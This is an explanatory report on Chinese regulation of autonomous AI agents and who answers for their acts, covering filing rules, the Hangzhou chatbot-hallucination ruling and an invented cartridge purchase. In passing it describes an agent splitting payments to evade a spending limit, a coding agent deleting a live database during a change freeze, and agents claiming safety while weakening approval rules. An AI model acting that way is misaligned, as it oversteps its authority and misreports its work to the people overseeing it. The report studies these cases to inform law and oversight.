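# How China regulates autonomous AI agents and assigns responsibility for what they do

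## What an AI agent is and who could answer for its actions

An AI agent is a computer system that takes a goal from a person and works out for itself how to reach it. Most current agents combine a large language model, the technology behind chatbots, with software that lets the model keep notes, use other programs and act on outside systems, for instance by sending a message or paying a bill. The usual Chinese word is 智能体 (*zhinengti*), though Chinese apps also use it for customised chatbot characters that only talk.

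China has no single AI law. Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* describes three layers of rules that apply instead: general statutes on cybersecurity, data and personal information; administrative measures for particular technologies, mostly from the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's main internet and AI regulator; and technical standards. Two documents from 2026 address newer problems. In May, three agencies issued a national policy on agents, the Implementation Opinions on the Standardized Application and Innovative Development of Intelligent Agents (the "Agent Policy"). In September, the Supreme People's Court released an opinion on disputes involving AI (the "Court Opinion"). All these instruments share one difficulty, which is that an agent can cause harm that no person chose, and someone may still have to pay for it.

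### From answering to acting

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes AI agents, which can cause harm directly, from chatbots, which often cause it when people act on the text they produce. The index documents 30 widely used products as of 31 December 2025 and set four conditions for including them. Each product had to make consequential decisions without continuous user input. It had to pursue a broad goal by breaking it into smaller ones, which in practice meant making at least three tool calls on its own (a tool call is a request to another program, such as a search engine or a payment service). It also had to be able to change things outside the conversation, and to handle vague instructions and unfamiliar tasks.

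For lawyers, the important feature of an AI agent is that it chooses how to achieve the user's goal. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) separates "goal autonomy", which only the human user has, from "solution autonomy", which the user hands to the agent. The agent selects the steps, revises them as information comes in, and may recruit other AI systems as assistants. An ordinary instruction can therefore lead to an act the user would never have approved.

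Products differ in how much they leave to the agent. In the index, OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent asked for the user's approval at checkout, while Perplexity's browser agent, Comet, continued without asking once the user had started it. Autonomy can also vary within one product. The same chat window may answer a question and then act on a website, and Staufer and colleagues warn that users may not anticipate which request will have real consequences. These observations are a year old and the products change quickly, but the variation still matters legally because an approval step puts a human decision immediately before the act.

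### An invented purchase

An office worker asks an agent to buy ten printer cartridges and sets a spending limit of 5,000 yuan. The cartridges cost 480 yuan each, so the correct total is 4,800 yuan. The agent misreads the seller's page, mistakes boxes of ten for single cartridges, and selects ten boxes worth 48,000 yuan. The spending limit blocks the payment. The agent then splits the order into ten payments of 4,800 yuan, one for each box, and all ten go through.

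Nobody decided to spend 48,000 yuan. The worker meant 5,000 yuan as a total, but the payment system checked each payment separately. The misreading is an ordinary mistake that a tired clerk could have made. The splitting is stranger, because a clerk who did that would know it evaded a limit, and the employer could discipline the clerk. With an agent, there may be only a record of its steps to examine, if anyone kept one.

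### The people between the agent and the harm

Several parties contributed to the purchase. A model developer trained the language model. An agent developer built the software that gives the model memory, tools and access to payments. A provider offers the finished service to others, and Chinese administrative rules place most of their duties on this party. The employer is the deployer, the organisation that uses the agent in its own operations. The office worker is the user, who gives the agent its task and permissions. A third party is someone who suffers harm without having helped cause it. In this purchase, that could be the seller, if it has to take back ninety unwanted cartridges. The employer also loses money, so the same organisation can be both a victim and a possible defendant.

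One company may also fill several roles. OpenAI controls both the model and the surrounding software of ChatGPT Agent. HubSpot, which sells business software, builds its Breeze agents on OpenAI's models and leaves much of the configuration to its customers. Staufer and colleagues describe agents like HubSpot's as a joint product of the platform and the business user, neither of whom fully controls or sees what the other contributes. Legal systems also use different terms for these roles. The European Union's AI Act, for example, calls the developer of a system a "provider".

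Knowledge is also divided among the parties in this chain. According to Reed and colleagues, developers know the weak points of their models but not how customers will use them. The firms that adapt a model for a particular purpose shape it for the setting where harm occurs, but they are often smaller and less technically capable. Users know their own task best but may not know about failures that someone further up the chain has already seen. Some risks are unknown to everyone because they arise only when separately built components interact. In the purchase example, anyone who knew three facts could have prevented the loss, but each fact might be known to a different party. The model developer might know that its model sometimes confuses units, the provider that the limit applies to each payment, and the worker that the office needs ten cartridges.

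### Responsibility for an act nobody chose

In 2004 Andreas Matthias named this difficulty the "responsibility gap". According to *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026), he argued that a learning machine acts in ways its manufacturer cannot foresee, so society must either ban the machine or accept that nobody is responsible for what it does. People usually hold the operator of an ordinary machine responsible, but *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) points out that an autonomous system may have no human operator. The office worker, for example, was not operating anything when the ten payments went out.

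*The AI Criminal Mastermind* also connects agents with an older problem from business ethics, the problem of "many hands", in which a company causes harm and so many people contributed that no individual is clearly responsible. This problem needs a different remedy from the problem of foresight. Better testing would help where nobody foresaw the danger, but where many people contributed, the law needs a rule that holds someone responsible or divides the loss, even if everybody foresaw the danger.

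Philosophers have since divided the gap further. *Consent Chain Degradation in Embodied Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) lists the four gaps that Santoni de Sio and Mecacci distinguish: in culpability, moral accountability, public accountability and active responsibility. A court that awards damages does not have to close all four, because it can order a company to pay without finding anyone morally culpable. (Danaher has argued that some responsibility gaps are even desirable, since they relieve people of tragic moral choices. An excess of printer cartridges is hardly tragic.)

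In the experiments reported in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), participants held developers causally responsible even when they saw the AI as the main cause of the outcome. When the researchers added a developer to the story, ratings of the human user fell, significantly in one condition and less in another, while ratings of the AI hardly changed. These intuitions do not settle what the law should be, but they suggest that each extra company in the chain makes the user seem less responsible.

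A more basic legal reply to Matthias is that responsibility has never required someone to have chosen the particular act. Employers, for example, answer for what their staff do. Reed and colleagues think this comparison only partly holds. Legal responsibility for both human agents and machines depends on which risks were foreseeable and what precautions people took, but AI agents are harder to predict than employees because they do not reach decisions as people do.

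Whether the purchase was foreseeable then depends largely on how specifically it is described. Nobody could have foreseen ten payments of 4,800 yuan for cartridges, but Reed and colleagues list among the known hazards that an agent might break through a constraint that blocks its goal. Under that broader description, the provider could have guarded against the purchase, for example by applying the limit to total spending. For regulated industries, Reed and colleagues suggest keeping the organisation that uses the AI primarily responsible, with developers and intermediaries sharing responsibility according to what each contributed, knew, controlled and could have prevented.

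### Duties beforehand, liability afterwards

A legal system can link an agent's act to a person through duties that regulators impose in advance, or through the courts after someone has suffered a loss and wants another party to bear it. In China, the duties include security assessments, labels on AI-generated content, and filing (备案), or registering a service or algorithm with a regulator, which records the company answerable for it. A company can breach these duties before anyone has suffered a loss.

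Each route has a weakness. A regulator could require spending limits to apply to the whole order, but only if it had thought of split payments. A court can deal with a trick that no official imagined if someone can still prove what happened. The two routes also affect each other. In *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes*, Zhao expects a company's safeguards, technical records and handling of complaints to influence how a court later judges its liability.

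Zhao describes three standards of liability in China's Civil Code. Under fault liability, the injured party must normally prove fault, harm and causation. Under presumed-fault liability, which applies only where a statute provides for it, the defendant must prove that it was not at fault. Under no-fault liability, which also needs a specific statutory basis, the defendant is liable regardless of fault.

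The Court Opinion makes fault the general rule for harm involving AI. With agents, the choice among the three standards largely determines who is disadvantaged when evidence is missing. Reed and colleagues note that a language model asked why it did something will produce a plausible explanation that need not be true. The lack of reliable evidence hurts the injured party under fault liability, but the defendant under presumed-fault liability.

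### The legal force of Chinese instruments

A Chinese document's authority depends on who issued it and in what form. Under the National People's Congress's *Legislation Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023), the Constitution ranks above statutes, statutes above the administrative regulations of the State Council (the central government), and those regulations above the rules of individual ministries and agencies. The instruments relevant to agents follow roughly this order, although the last three have no fixed rank among themselves.

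| Instrument | Issuer | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| Statute, such as the Civil Code | National People's Congress or its Standing Committee | Binding; only the Constitution ranks higher |
| Judicial interpretation | Supreme People's Court | Binding on courts, which can base a judgment on it |
| Departmental rule, such as the 2023 measures on generative AI | Ministries and agencies, including the CAC | Binding, within the limits of higher law |
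| Mandatory standard (GB), such as the 2025 standard on labels for AI-generated content | Standardisation Administration | Binding in specified areas |
| Policy opinion, such as the Agent Policy | Ministries and agencies | Not binding in itself; indicates what regulators want |
| Judicial policy document, such as the Court Opinion | Supreme People's Court | No legal force, but strong influence on judges |
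| Recommended standard (GB/T) | Standardisation Administration | Voluntary; regulators and companies use it as a benchmark |

A ministry may not use a departmental rule to reduce people's rights or add to their obligations without a basis in a statute or in a State Council regulation, decision or order. It therefore needs such a basis to impose a new binding duty on agent providers. According to Legal 500, the article on AI that the legislature added to the Cybersecurity Law in 2025 provides one, though the article contains no detailed obligations.

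The Supreme People's Court mostly issues judicial interpretations without a particular case before it, drawing on many earlier disputes in the lower courts. The Legislation Law provides for these interpretations but leaves them out of its ranking of legislation. China Justice Observer's *How Many Laws Are There in China?* puts them level with administrative regulations, but according to the blog Supreme People's Court Monitor (2021), it is unclear how far they bind institutions outside the courts.

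The Supreme People's Court's judicial interpretations are easy to recognise by name. Under the court's own provisions, as summarised by China Justice Observer, each must be called an interpretation, provision, rule, reply or decision. The court's opinions are generally policy documents. Supreme People's Court Monitor's *Supreme People's Court's AI Policy Document* (2026) explains that the court chose this lesser form for AI because it intends interpretations to stay in place for a long time and drafting them is often slow.

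The lesser form can still change a lot. Nie Youlun (聂友伦, 2025), in *司法解释性质文件备案审查的困局与出路*, a study of how the legislature oversees such documents, explains that judges may cite them in their reasoning but may not base a judgment on them. Lower courts still find it hard to depart from them, because the Supreme People's Court supervises their work and the appeal system reinforces its authority. Nie's main example is drunk driving. In 2013 the court, the national prosecutor's office and the police ministry issued a strict opinion on the offence. Chinese courts concluded about 90,000 dangerous-driving cases that year, or 9.5% of all criminal cases, and 319,000 in 2019, or 24.6%. A more lenient opinion followed in 2023, and new cases fell by 12.93% in the first half of 2024 compared with a year earlier. More cars and more roadside checks may explain part of the rise, but they hardly explain the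 fall. Police and prosecutors had also signed both opinions, and they decide which drivers reach a court. In a civil dispute over an agent's purchase, the Court Opinion can affect the outcome only through the judges.

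## 2022 to 2025: earlier AI rules make the service provider answerable

Before 2026 the CAC and its partner ministries regulated AI one technology at a time. Their rules on recommendation algorithms took effect in March 2022, on synthetic media in January 2023, on generative AI in August 2023, and on labels for AI-generated content in September 2025. The amended Cybersecurity Law followed in January 2026. None of these texts mentions agents. The ministries wrote their rules out of concern about news feeds, deepfakes and chatbots, and each time they made the provider answerable, which regulators can find, question and punish.

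### A register of algorithms

The 2022 rules apply to online services that use algorithms to choose what people see. They define these algorithms broadly, to include search filters, rankings, generated content and "dispatching and decision-making" algorithms (*Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions*, translated by Toner, Creemers and Webster, 2022). The last category would fit the software that platforms use to assign jobs to workers. Article 7 gives the provider "primary responsibility" for the security of its algorithms and requires it to have review procedures, an incident plan and suitable staff.

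A provider must file with the CAC within ten working days of launch if its service could influence public opinion or mobilise people. It submits its name, the type of algorithm, the field of use and a self-assessment. If the papers are complete, the CAC has 30 working days to publish the entry and issue a filing number, which the provider displays in its app with a link to the entry. Anyone with a complaint can then look up the company behind the app. The number alone is weak evidence that the algorithm is safe, because Article 25 requires only complete paperwork for the CAC to issue it. These providers must also carry out a security assessment, and officials may conduct their own.

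All providers under these rules must keep network records, run a complaint channel with published deadlines and let users turn off personalised recommendations. If an algorithm has a major effect on users' rights and interests, the provider must explain it and bear liability "according to the law". Penalties are modest. Regulators normally begin with a warning and an order to correct the problem. They fine the provider only if it refuses or the case is serious, and the fine ranges from 10,000 to 100,000 yuan, at most about twice the price of the cartridges in the invented purchase.

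### Real names for synthetic media

"Deep synthesis" is the Chinese legal term for generating text, images, sound, video or virtual scenes with deep learning and similar techniques. *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (2022), available in English in the policy database AGORA, divides duties among providers, users and the providers' "technical supporters". A technical supporter, such as a company that supplies a voice-cloning model for someone else's app, must manage its training data, review its algorithms periodically and complete a filing, so regulators can hold it responsible as well as the app's provider.

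Providers must verify each user's identity, for example through a mobile number, an identity card or a company's registration code, and may not let unverified users publish. They must also review what users enter and what the system produces, keep logs, and mark the output in a way that does not interfere with its use. When the output could mislead the public, as a cloned voice or a swapped face might, they must also add a visible label. An investigator with a fake video can, in principle, use the mark to find the service and the service's logs to find the account holder. App stores must check that a service has completed its assessment and filing.

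### The provider as producer

The clearest statement of the provider's position is in Article 9 of the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), which begins, in AGORA's English text, "Providers shall bear responsibility as the producers of online information content". Under the Cybersecurity Law, a company that hosts other people's posts must stop any prohibited information it discovers. Article 9 instead treats a chatbot's answers as the provider's own content, although a user asked for them and no employee wrote them.

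Article 9 also makes the provider responsible for any personal information involved and requires it to sign a service agreement with registered users that sets out both sides' rights and obligations. A provider can be any organisation or individual that uses the technology to offer a service, including through a programmable interface, which lets one company's software use another's model. A model company and the app company that buys access from it may therefore both be providers of the same answer. The measures contain no rule for dividing responsibility between them. They also contain no rule on compensation, so Article 9 makes a company answerable to regulators but does not by itself give an injured person a claim for damages.

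The provider's other duties follow from its control of the service. It must stop generating illegal content and remove it, retrain or otherwise correct the model, and report to the authorities. If it discovers a user breaking the law with the service, it must warn, restrict or cut off that user and keep the records. It must also provide a complaint channel and, if the service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, complete a security assessment and an algorithm filing. Penalties come mostly from other statutes. Where those set no penalty, regulators can warn the provider, criticise it publicly, order corrections and finally suspend the service. The measures themselves add no fine.

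Article 2 excludes companies, universities and other bodies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China from the measures. Duan Zhichao, Cai Kemeng and Jin Jin (2023) explain in *平衡与发展*, an analysis for the law firm Han Kun, that the CAC added this exclusion after public comments on its April 2023 draft. Duan, Cai and Jin expected it to lighten the burden on research and reassure companies that wanted to connect generative AI to their internal work.

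### The provider's name inside the file

The deep synthesis rules did not specify what the mark on a generated file had to contain. Under Article 5 of the labelling measures, which appear in English as AGORA's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025), the provider must write its name or code and a reference number for the content into the file's metadata. Software reads this descriptive data, but viewers normally do not see it. The accompanying mandatory national standard, as translated in Geopolitechs' *China's mandatory national standards on AI generated content labeling*, again defines providers as those serving the public, including through programmable interfaces.

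Platforms that spread content must check for this hidden label. If they find it, they tell viewers that AI generated the content. If they find no label but the user declares AI involvement, they say that AI may have generated it. If they detect only traces of AI generation, they say that they suspect it. The platform then adds its own name or code to the metadata. Users must declare AI-generated content when they publish it, and nobody may maliciously remove or forge a label. A user may ask for a file without a visible label, but the provider must first set out the user's labelling duties in the service agreement, and must keep the relevant logs for at least six months.

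Metadata in a picture file can identify the company whose system made the picture, but a screenshot does not preserve it. When an agent makes a payment or changes a database, there may be no file to carry such metadata. Even if there is, the required label does not have to identify the person who gave the instruction.

### Cybersecurity duties inside the company

In October 2025 the legislature amended the Cybersecurity Law. According to Geopolitechs' *After Ten Years, China Amended its Cybersecurity Law*, members of the legislature's Standing Committee, local governments and members of the public had asked for a response to the rapid spread of AI. The resulting Article 20 commits the state to support AI research, algorithms, training data and computing power, improve ethical norms, and strengthen risk monitoring and security supervision. These commitments apply only to the state, so a company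 cannot breach the article.

The older parts of the law matter more for agents. They place duties on "network operators", a term that includes network owners, managers and service providers, according to CSET's *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2026), a translation by a Georgetown University research centre. A company that runs an agent only for its own staff therefore has duties under this law, although the generative AI measures exempt it. It must designate people responsible for cybersecurity, protect its data against theft and tampering, and keep logs of the network's state and any security incidents for at least six months.

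Officials can also fine those people personally. For a failure to protect an ordinary network, Article 61 provides the following scale:

| Circumstances | Fine on the company (yuan) | Fine on responsible individuals (yuan) |
|---|---|---|
| Breach, alongside a warning and an order to correct it | 10,000–50,000 (optional) | None |
| Refusal to correct it, or harm to cybersecurity | 50,000–500,000 | 10,000–100,000 |
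| Severe consequences, such as a large-scale data leak | 500,000–2 million | 50,000–200,000 |
| Exceptionally severe consequences, such as the loss of critical infrastructure's main functions | 2 million–10 million | 200,000–1 million |

Before the amendment, the maximum fine was 100,000 yuan for an ordinary network operator and 1 million yuan for an operator of critical infrastructure, according to the Library of Congress's *China* (2026). The law had applied abroad only to attacks on China's critical infrastructure, and the amendment extended it to any foreign activity that endangers the country's cybersecurity.

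These duties fit some accidents with agents quite well. *Boiling the Frog* (Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues, 2026) recounts reports that a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a live database during a freeze on changes, affecting records of more than 1,200 executives and companies. The Chinese law defines cybersecurity to include preventing accidents and preserving the integrity of data, so a Chinese company that let an agent do this could face questions about its access controls. The cartridge purchase would raise no such questions, because the network worked as intended and the only harm was financial.

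### Decisions about people

The Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021, also applies inside companies. Its duties fall on whoever decides why and how to process personal information, whether that is an employer, a bank or an AI provider. Article 24 governs automated decisions, in which a program analyses or assesses a person's behaviour, interests, finances, health or credit and makes a decision on that basis (China Daily, *Personal Information Protection Law of the People's Republic of China*, 2021). The process must be transparent and the result fair, and sellers may not use such decisions to charge people unreasonably different prices. Companies that use automated marketing must offer either an option that ignores personal characteristics or a way to refuse (Xinhua, 2021).

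When an automated decision has a major impact on someone's rights and interests, that person may demand an explanation and refuse a decision made solely by automated means. If a company's agent rejects a job applicant after scoring her CV, she can ask the company why and insist that a human take part. She does not have to work out which developer wrote the scoring software. If unlawful processing harms her, the presumed-fault standard in Article 69 applies to the company.

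Article 24 doesn't say how much a human must do before a decision is no longer made "solely" by a program. A manager who approves two hundred rejections in one morning has taken part in some sense. The right belongs to the person whom the program assesses, so it doesn't help the office worker whose agent bought too many cartridges, because that agent assessed a web page and a price.

Agents also make it difficult to obtain consent. The law generally requires companies to notify people and get their consent before processing their information, but many agents read whatever is on the screen. Reed Smith, an international law firm, warns in a 2026 analysis of agents in China that they may capture and transfer personal information that never appears in their output. For example, an agent may read a colleague's messages in another open window without the colleague ever finding out.

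### Where agents do not fit

Legal 500 calls these scattered rules "ill-equipped" for agents, citing the loss of user control and the allocation of liability. The simplest gap is internal use. Suppose the employer in the cartridge example built its purchasing agent from a freely available model and let only its own staff use it. Because the employer offers nothing to the public, it is not a provider under the generative AI measures and has nothing to file under them. Its cybersecurity and personal information duties still apply, but they don't cover spending. If the employer had bought a commercial agent instead, the vendor would normally be a provider.

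The boundary between internal and public use is not entirely clear. Reed Smith expects regulators to treat a company as serving the public once it packages an internal tool for customers or suppliers, and advises that the company will then need to file. The written rules require filing only for services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people, and a purchasing agent seems unlikely to do either. If Reed Smith is right, officials read the requirement broadly, which brings more agents into the register but makes it harder to predict which ones must be filed. In practice, a foreign company without a presence in China cannot file.

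Even for a provider that has filed, the duties are designed mainly for content. When an agent writes a defamatory post, Article 9 applies directly and the provider can delete the post. When the agent pays a seller, only the confirmation message is content, and the remedies in the measures (stop generating, stop transmitting, remove) do not return the money. Reviewing the text would not have caught the split order either, because each of the ten payment requests contained only lawful text.

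Bisconti and colleagues tested how far an agent's actions can diverge from what it says. They gave nine models a simulated office workspace and a series of ordinary editing tasks, then added a risky request. They counted a failure only if the agent left a file in an unsafe state, regardless of what it wrote in reply. The agents failed in 44.4% of cases, with rates from 20.5% for the best model to 92.9% for the worst. The researchers built the scenarios to provoke failures, so the figures do not measure how often agents go wrong in ordinary offices. The results still support checking what an agent has changed, because a model can give a reassuring answer while weakening an approval rule.

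The rules are harder to apply when one company's agent hires another's. Real-name checks connect an account to its holder, and a service agreement connects the provider to its registered user. The second provider may therefore see only the first company's account, not the person who gave the original task. Even if both companies keep good logs, the older rules do not require a shared reference number for tracing a task from one company's logs to the other's. Reed Smith finds no clear answer in existing law on how to divide liability among agent developers, model providers, deploying companies and employees, and recommends settling it by contract, for instance with indemnity clauses. Such a contract can divide the loss only among the companies that signed it, which do not include the seller with ninety unwanted cartridges.

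China is not unusual in this. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) compares seven countries and the European Union, and notes that existing policies often do not directly address who may authorise an agent, who monitors it and who can intervene. Chinese enforcement has also concentrated on older concerns. According to Legal 500, the CAC's nationwide campaign of April 2026 targeted missing filings and labels, weak security reviews, training data, and false or harmful content. A company could comply on all these points and still sell an agent that splits payments.

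### The order to spread agents

While the CAC was enforcing these rules, the central government was pushing for much wider use of agents. In August 2025 the State Council issued its "AI Plus" policy, available in English as CSET's *Opinions of the State Council on Deepening the Implementation* (2025). The State Council set targets of over 70% adoption for "new generation" smart terminals and agents by 2027 and over 90% by 2030, but did not explain what the percentages measure. The targets also combine agents with smart terminals, which include AI-equipped phones, cars, home appliances and wearables, so China could conceivably meet them with relatively few people delegating anything to an agent.

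The State Council wants agents used in finance, law, logistics and trade, and in jobs that are dangerous or short of workers. It also calls for an "Agent as a Service" industry and for arrangements that tolerate trial and error. In the same document, it tells officials to improve AI legislation, security assessments and filing. It addressed the document to provincial governments and its own ministries, so the three agencies that wrote the Agent Policy the following May already had instructions to promote agents as well as to control them.

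## January 2026: a Hangzhou court rules that a chatbot's promise does not bind its provider

The administrative rules made providers responsible to regulators for the text their chatbots generate, but did not settle whether a user could hold a provider to that text in court. The Hangzhou Internet Court, which hears disputes that arise online, addressed that question in a small claim about a college campus. The Chinese press reported the judgment in January 2026 as the country's first on an AI "hallucination", meaning false information that a model presents as fact.

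### A campus and 100,000 yuan

A man surnamed Liang registered with a general-purpose chatbot in March 2025 and accepted its user agreement. Song Duoyun and Wu Yong'an (宋朵云、吴永安, 2026) report in *全国首例生成式AI“幻觉”引发侵权之诉* that on 29 June he asked the chatbot about applying to a college and received false information about one of the campuses. When he objected, the chatbot replied that the campus did exist and offered him 100,000 yuan if its information was wrong. Liang then gave it the admissions details from the college's website, and it admitted the error and suggested that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. He sued there for 9,999 yuan.

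The company argued that a model's output was not a declaration by the company, that it had taken reasonable care, and that Liang had lost nothing. The court agreed and dismissed the claim, and neither side appealed. Ivy Liang, of the law firm Gowling WLG, dates the ruling to January 2026, but it must be slightly older. The court announced on 29 December 2025 that the judgment had taken effect, according to Song Haiyan and Wang Mo (宋海燕、王默, 2026) in *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI "Hallucinations"*, an analysis for the law firm King & Wood Mallesons. The full judgment was not public when they wrote, so outsiders know the reasoning mainly from the court's summary and press reports.

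### Whose promise it was

A contract in Chinese law requires declarations of intent (意思表示), which are outward expressions of a will to create, change or end a legal relationship. Only a "civil subject" can make one, which under the Civil Code means a natural person, a legal person such as a company, or an organisation without legal personality, such as a partnership. Liang could enforce the promise only if it was a declaration of intent by the chatbot or by the company behind it.

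AI belongs to none of these categories, so the court held that the chatbot could not make a declaration of its own. For the same reason, it could not be the company's messenger, who delivers someone else's declaration, or its agent, who makes a declaration for someone else within an agreed authority. It also could not be the company's representative, as a chairman is when he signs for the firm.

The court also found that the company had not expressed its own intention through the software, as a shop does through a vending machine. The company had not used the model to set or convey an intention to pay compensation, and no evidence showed that it had ever agreed to be bound by the model's output. Social attitudes and trading habits also did not yet make it reasonable for Liang to rely on a randomly generated promise. Cheng Xiao, a law professor at Tsinghua University whose comment appears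 with Song Duoyun and Wu's account, adds that the user agreement counted against Liang.

Only the point about civil subjects concerns AI in general. The other points depend on what this company did and what people expected of chatbots in 2025, both of which could differ in another case. *China GenAI Litigation Update* (Ran, Huang and colleagues, 2026) notes that Chinese judgments are informational and do not bind later courts.

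The ruling is compatible with the 2023 measures on generative AI, which treat the provider as the producer of its chatbot's answers. A provider can be responsible for what its chatbot says without being bound by the chatbot's promises, just as a publisher can be responsible for a novel's contents without owing the money that a character in it promises.

### Whether the company had been careless

Liang also argued that the false information had wronged him, whether or not the promise was binding. The court applied a fault standard to this claim. It classed the chatbot as a service, so the no-fault rules for defective products did not apply. According to Song Duoyun and Wu, the court reasoned that a general chatbot has no specific use to inspect its quality against, that its text is not usually highly dangerous, and that the provider cannot sufficiently foresee or control each answer. The court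 also feared that no-fault liability would hold back the industry.

The kind of loss mattered as well. Liang said that he had missed a chance to apply and had spent money checking the information and pursuing his rights. These are purely economic losses. Nobody had injured him, damaged his property or attacked his reputation, so the court would not infer a wrong from the loss alone and asked whether the company had broken a duty of care. It named three:

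- **Illegal content.** The provider must strictly review content that the law prohibits. Cheng reads this as a duty to achieve a result, so that generating such content is enough to establish fault.
- **Warnings.** The provider must tell users conspicuously that answers may be wrong. Where a question touches on major interests, such as someone's safety or property, it must give a direct warning at that moment.
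- **Reliability.** The provider must use the technical measures that are usual in the industry to make answers more accurate, though it need not guarantee that they are correct.

The company had placed notices on its welcome page, in its user agreement and in the chat interface. It used retrieval-augmented generation, in which the software looks up documents before the model answers. Song Haiyan and Wang report that the court also credited the company for completing the required security filings and assessments, so meeting a duty to regulators counted as evidence of care in a private dispute. They add that the court would expect more of services in health care, psychological counselling or emotional companionship.

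Liang also produced no evidence that he had missed an application or paid anything extra. He had found the correct information himself, and the court concluded that the false information had not materially affected his decision about where to apply. He would have lost on these points even if the company had been careless. The court's account of the three duties gives providers a good idea of what judges expect, but it has not been tested in a case with a serious loss.

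A provider can be held liable when its AI causes a different kind of harm. *技术不是“免责牌”，人工智能提供者需承担更多社会责任* (2026), an article from the court system's newspaper, mentions Liang's case alongside another in which a court held a provider liable after its AI invented a criminal charge. An invented charge can damage a person's reputation, which Chinese law protects more strongly than a person's interest in avoiding an expense.

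### Software with permission to buy

In English, "agent" can mean either a kind of software or a person who acts for someone else. Chinese uses separate words, 智能体 for the software and 代理人 (*dailiren*) for the person. The court's point about civil subjects applies to an AI agent that buys printer cartridges just as it applied to Liang's chatbot, so neither can be a *dailiren*.

The rest of the court's reasoning counts against a company that uses an AI agent to buy things. A company that gives an agent a task, an account and a budget is using it to express the company's own intention to buy. A seller who receives an order and the money for it has much better grounds for relying on them than Liang had for relying on a sum in a chat window, and may have no way of telling that software placed the order. After the ruling, Xiao Wan (肖芄), who heads the Hangzhou court's cross-border trade division,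 advised the public to treat generative AI as an aid to writing and searching, never as a substitute for their own decisions, but people buy purchasing agents to make decisions for them.

Article 48 of the E-Commerce Law, available in English as China Daily's *Electronic Commerce Law of the People's Republic of China* (2018), also covers the purchase. When parties use an "automatic information system" to conclude or perform a contract, their act "shall have legal effect on the parties using such a system". The law's Chinese text limits its scope to the online sale of goods and services and excludes financial products, so it would cover cartridges but not, say, an investment fund.

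The article does not define an automatic information system, but nothing in its wording requires one to be predictable, so it seems to cover software that works out its own steps. A company might still argue that legislators never meant to include such software, because they passed the article in 2018, when automatic information systems mostly followed fixed instructions. The UNCITRAL Model Law on Automated Contracting (2024), the United Nations trade law commission's template for national legislation, avoids this doubt by expressly including systems that operate in a "non-deterministic" way. It also provides that a contract is not invalid merely because no human reviewed it. Zhai argues in *Autonomous systems* (2026) that existing contract law can deal with contracts made by AI, including unexpected outputs, without special rules, although the argument is not specific to China.

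### The company and its ninety spare cartridges

In the hypothetical purchase, the AI agent ordered ten boxes of cartridges instead of ten single cartridges. Under Article 49 of the E-Commerce Law, a contract normally exists once a user successfully submits an order for goods that a seller has offered online. Article 48 gives that order legal effect for the party using the system. The company therefore has a contract with the supplier for all ten boxes, at least initially.

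The 5,000 yuan spending limit does not clearly help the company. If the worker had ordered the boxes by hand, Article 170 of the Civil Code would have made the company responsible for what an employee did in its name and within his duties. The company could not have enforced an internal limit against a seller who acted in good faith, and the supplier did not know about the limit.

The company might argue that the software was an agent that exceeded its authority. Under Article 171, such an act does not bind the principal unless the principal ratifies it (Article 172 makes an exception where the other side had reason to believe in the authority). An innocent seller can then demand performance or compensation from the unauthorised agent personally, but this claim would be worthless against software, which owns nothing. The Hangzhou court's reasoning rules out the company's argument. Its refusal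 to give AI legal personality protects the seller here, because something that cannot be a *dailiren* cannot be an unauthorised one either.

The company's better argument is mistake. The E-Commerce Law leaves the general rules of civil law in force, and Article 147 of the Civil Code lets a party ask a court to revoke an act based on a "serious misunderstanding". Under the Supreme People's Court's 2022 interpretation of the Code's general part, this includes errors about quantity, specification and price, if the party would not have made the declaration without the error. Mistaking boxes for single cartridges fits that description very well.

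It is less clear who misunderstood. The worker knew what the office needed and never saw the seller's page. The software misread the page, but it has no understanding that the law recognises. A judge could treat the misreading as an error in transmission, because the 2022 interpretation also allows revocation when a third person passes on a declaration wrongly. But the Hangzhou court has said that AI cannot be a messenger, so the judge would have to apply the rule by analogy. It would be simpler to attribute both the order and the misreading to the company, since it would be odd to treat the order as the company's but not the mistake behind it.

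The ten split payments came from a different fault, but they make the company less sympathetic because a judge may well ask why it let software pay repeatedly with no cap on the total. The supplier may also be partly at fault. Article 50 of the E-Commerce Law requires sellers to let users correct input errors before they submit an order. Liu Mei (刘美, 2024), in *论电子商务经营者的信息义务*, explains the rule as a way to protect users of automated systems from making mistaken declarations. A correction page does little to help a worker who never sees it, but a page that left the units unclear would make it easier to blame the supplier for part of the loss.

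If the company wins, both sides return what they received, and the party at fault compensates the other. The company has to act within 90 days of when it knew or should have known of the mistake. If the court treats the ten payments as ten contracts, the company might keep one box, which holds the ten cartridges it wanted, and return the other nine at its own expense. It can't use the seven-day right to return online purchases, because that right belongs to consumers.

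### Whether the payments were authorised

The company could also seek compensation from the payment firm. Under Article 57 of the E-Commerce Law, a payment provider must compensate users for unauthorised payments unless it proves that the user's fault caused them. The company would argue that it had authorised only 5,000 yuan in total. The payment firm would argue that each payment came from the right account and stayed within the limit as the company had set it, and it would probably have the stronger argument. Article 55 also requires users to check the amount and the payee before they issue a payment instruction, but no person does this when an AI agent pays by itself.

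Lu Lei, a deputy governor of China's central bank, has said that current industry rules and dispute procedures are designed for transactions in which a human makes the final decision and do not suit those that AI agents initiate, as Wu Yu (吴雨, 2026) reports in *财经深一度｜当AI帮人决策“买单”，如何筑牢支付安全底线*. Alipay's AI payment service had handled more than 300 million transactions by the end of June 2026, but Wu describes agent payment worldwide as still at the "assisted" stage, in which a person confirms the final payment. The Civil Code already deals with ordinary human mistakes, such as a worker confirming a payment for the wrong goods.

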